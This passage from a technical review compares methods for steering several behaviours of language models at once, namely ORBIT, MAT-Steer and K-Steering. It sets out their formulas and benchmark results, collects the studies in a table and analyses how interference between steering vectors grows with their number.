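ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates part of the activation instead of adding to it. For each behaviour, it takes the difference of means b_k and the main remaining direction of variation among the training pairs. These directions span a shared subspace with at most two dimensions per behaviour. The part of the activation outside this subspace stays the same.

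For each token, the method measures the activation h along every b_k, scaled to length 1. A behaviour with a positive reading needs no correction. If the reading is negative, its size becomes the gate g_k, which sets how much that behaviour counts in the target direction:

$$g_k = \max(0, -\langle h, b_k\rangle), \qquad t = \frac{\sum_k g_k b_k}{\big\|\sum_k g_k b_k\big\|}$$

The method then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace to point along t, without changing its length. If two perpendicular behaviours have readings of −1 and −3 and the rest of the subspace is empty, the new readings are 1 and 3. ORBIT does this twice in every layer. It can also add a boost, which is a multiple of each difference of means, scaled by the same gate.

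On traits, ORBIT's average gain fell only from 2.09 with one target to 1.73 with three, a much smaller decline than with plain addition. On tones, its gain fell almost as steeply as with addition. If ORBIT's main benefit came from handling overlap, we would expect it to help more on tones, where some pairs of vectors overlap strongly, than on traits, where most cosines are small.

The researchers also compared ORBIT with methods that rotate each behaviour separately and then combine the results. The shared subspace made little difference for concise and expert, which are known to overlap strongly (cosine −0.45). ORBIT reached an average score of 7.03 for this pair and the best separate method reached 6.91, compared with 6.63 without steering. ORBIT scored 8.75 for empathy and 3.44 for sycophancy, while no separate method exceeded 7.56 for empathy or 2.00 for sycophancy.

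Most of ORBIT's gain seems to come from the boost. Across pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, rotation alone raised the average score from 2.13 to 2.43, and adding the standard boost raised it to 3.51. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12, but coherence fell from 82 to 57 out of 100. Plain addition did not exceed 2.16 at any strength. ORBIT's advantage may therefore come mainly from adding vectors throughout the network, and only on tokens with negative readings.

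General ability hardly changed as the number of behaviours rose. Qwen2.5-7B solved 85% of a small set of school mathematics problems without steering and with one, two or three target behaviours. Its MMLU score fell from 67% to between 65% and 66%. Raj, by contrast, measured a ten-point loss on mathematics when steering a single behaviour at every token.

### Gates and gradients

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, also limit how many vectors act on a token. Their method, MAT-Steer, learns a vector θ_k and a gate G_k for each behaviour:

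$$x' = x + \sum_k G_k(x)\,\theta_k, \qquad G_k(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\langle w_k,x\rangle+\beta_k)}}$$

The gate lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the activation. Training makes the steered activations of undesirable answers resemble those of desirable ones. It also penalises gates that open on desirable answers, gates that open together on undesirable ones, and overlap between the vectors. After steering, the method rescales the activation to its original length.

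Gates should reduce interference with all features, whereas perpendicular steering vectors protect only the other targets. In the running example, three vectors at strength 2 use 12 units of squared strength, slightly more than the 11.8 left after the natural features. If one gate is fully open on each token and the others are closed, the vectors use 4 units.

MAT-Steer raised accuracy on tests of truthfulness, bias and toxicity by 8.5 to 12 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B. On HelpSteer, a set of prompts for rating qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, it beat an ungated steering method in 72% of comparisons and the strongest competing steering method in 56%. Ghasemi and colleagues got much weaker results. In their tests, MAT-Steer raised the average trait score by only 0.09 for two traits and 0.07 for three, and it lowered helpfulness on HelpSteer from 3.47 to 3.23 out of 4. The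 method may depend heavily on its training data and settings.

K-Steering replaces fixed vectors with the gradient of a classifier, a small neural network trained to recognise all the target behaviours from an activation. During generation, the method moves each activation in the direction that most increases the classifier's scores for the targets. Because the classifier is nonlinear, this direction can change with the behaviours already present, whereas a linear classifier would give a fixed sum of readout directions.

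In Ghasemi and colleagues' tests, K-Steering had little effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did not raise the average score even for a single tone, and coherence was almost the same as without steering. The gradient steps were probably too small, so this is weak evidence about how well gradient-based steering handles overlapping directions.

### Comparison with the limit on squared strengths

The table brings the experiments together. A dash marks the absence of a usable figure.

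| Experiment | Behaviours at once | Cosines between vectors | Strength | Effect on targets | Fluency or ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Weij and colleagues, merged | 5 | — | equal or individually tuned | 1 moved substantially as intended | some merged vectors gave uniform answers |
| van der Weij and colleagues, separate layers | 5 | — | −2 to 2 | 2 moved reliably, 2 weakly | next-token accuracy down a couple of points at ±1 |
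| Kang and colleagues, language and conciseness | 2 | near 0 | 4 to 8 in Llama, 40 to 80 in Qwen | usually below a prompt | included in the score |
| Feng and colleagues | 2 | small for most unrelated traits | — | both moved as intended | — |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | 2 or 3 | 0.03 to 0.87 for the main pairs | −2 to 2, rescaled for each vector | setting values beat addition | — |
| Hoppe and colleagues, in sequence | 3 | reduced by training | tuned for each trait | moved by 0.7 to 1.4 points out of 5 | perplexity up 46% |
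| Ghasemi and colleagues, plain addition on tones | 1 to 5 | −0.45 to 0.46 | largest that kept text coherent | gain of 2.2 for one, 0.4 for three | coherence 86 to 87, from about 91 |
| Ghasemi and colleagues, ORBIT on traits | 1 to 3 | mostly small | boost tuned for each combination | gain of 2.1 for one, 1.7 for three | coherence 89 to 90, from about 93 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, MAT-Steer | 3 | pushed towards 0 | learned for each token | accuracy up 8.5 to 12 points | — |

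The strengths in these experiments are multipliers of particular vectors, so we can't tell whether they were above or below the derived limit. In the running example, that limit allows two behaviours at strength 2.

Most of these studies also used too few behaviours to test how interference grows. If chance overlap causes the interference, steering two behaviours at equal strength instead of one raises the typical readout error by only 41%, and steering three raises it by 73%. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Kang and colleagues combined a language vector at strength 4 with a conciseness vector at strength 6. The total squared strength is the same as for the conciseness vector alone at about 7.2, which is within the range they had already tested for single vectors. Success with such a pair is compatible with the condition but hardly tests it. Van der Weij and colleagues used five behaviours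 but did not vary the number.

Ghasemi and colleagues' results allow a rough test of the growth rate. They chose the strength of plain addition so that the text stayed coherent, and coherence was similar for one, two and three targets. If coherence depended on total squared strength, the strength available to each vector should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of vectors, or 71% of the single-target strength with two targets and 58% with three. If gains are proportional to strength, they should fall by the same factors.

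The gains from plain addition fell much faster, to 34% and 19% for tones and to 37% and 22% for traits. A shared budget for random interference therefore cannot fully explain the decline. Cancellation between opposing vectors, unequal vector lengths, conflicts between the behaviours and the change in scoring could all contribute. With ORBIT, the gains on traits fell only to 91% and 83%, more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. ORBIT does not change tokens with positive readings, so the number of targets may poorly predict how much it changes the activations.

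Ghasemi and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with four and five tones. Plain addition scored 4.64 with four tones and 4.58 with five, and ORBIT scored 5.16 and 4.90, with coherence falling to 82 for five tones. They give no unsteered scores for these cases, but the unsteered score with three targets was 5.16, so steering four or five tones may not have improved the average score.

Hoppe and colleagues report that the largest safe strength for each trait falls as more traits become active, as the condition predicts. They give no figures for how quickly it falls.

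A cleaner test would compare s unrelated vectors, each at strength c, with one vector at strength c√s in the same layer. If the s vectors are perpendicular and all have unit length, both interventions add a vector of the same length, so normalisation affects them equally. Chance overlap should then disturb untargeted readouts by the same typical amount. Greater disturbance from the group would point to shared directions or to interactions in later layers.
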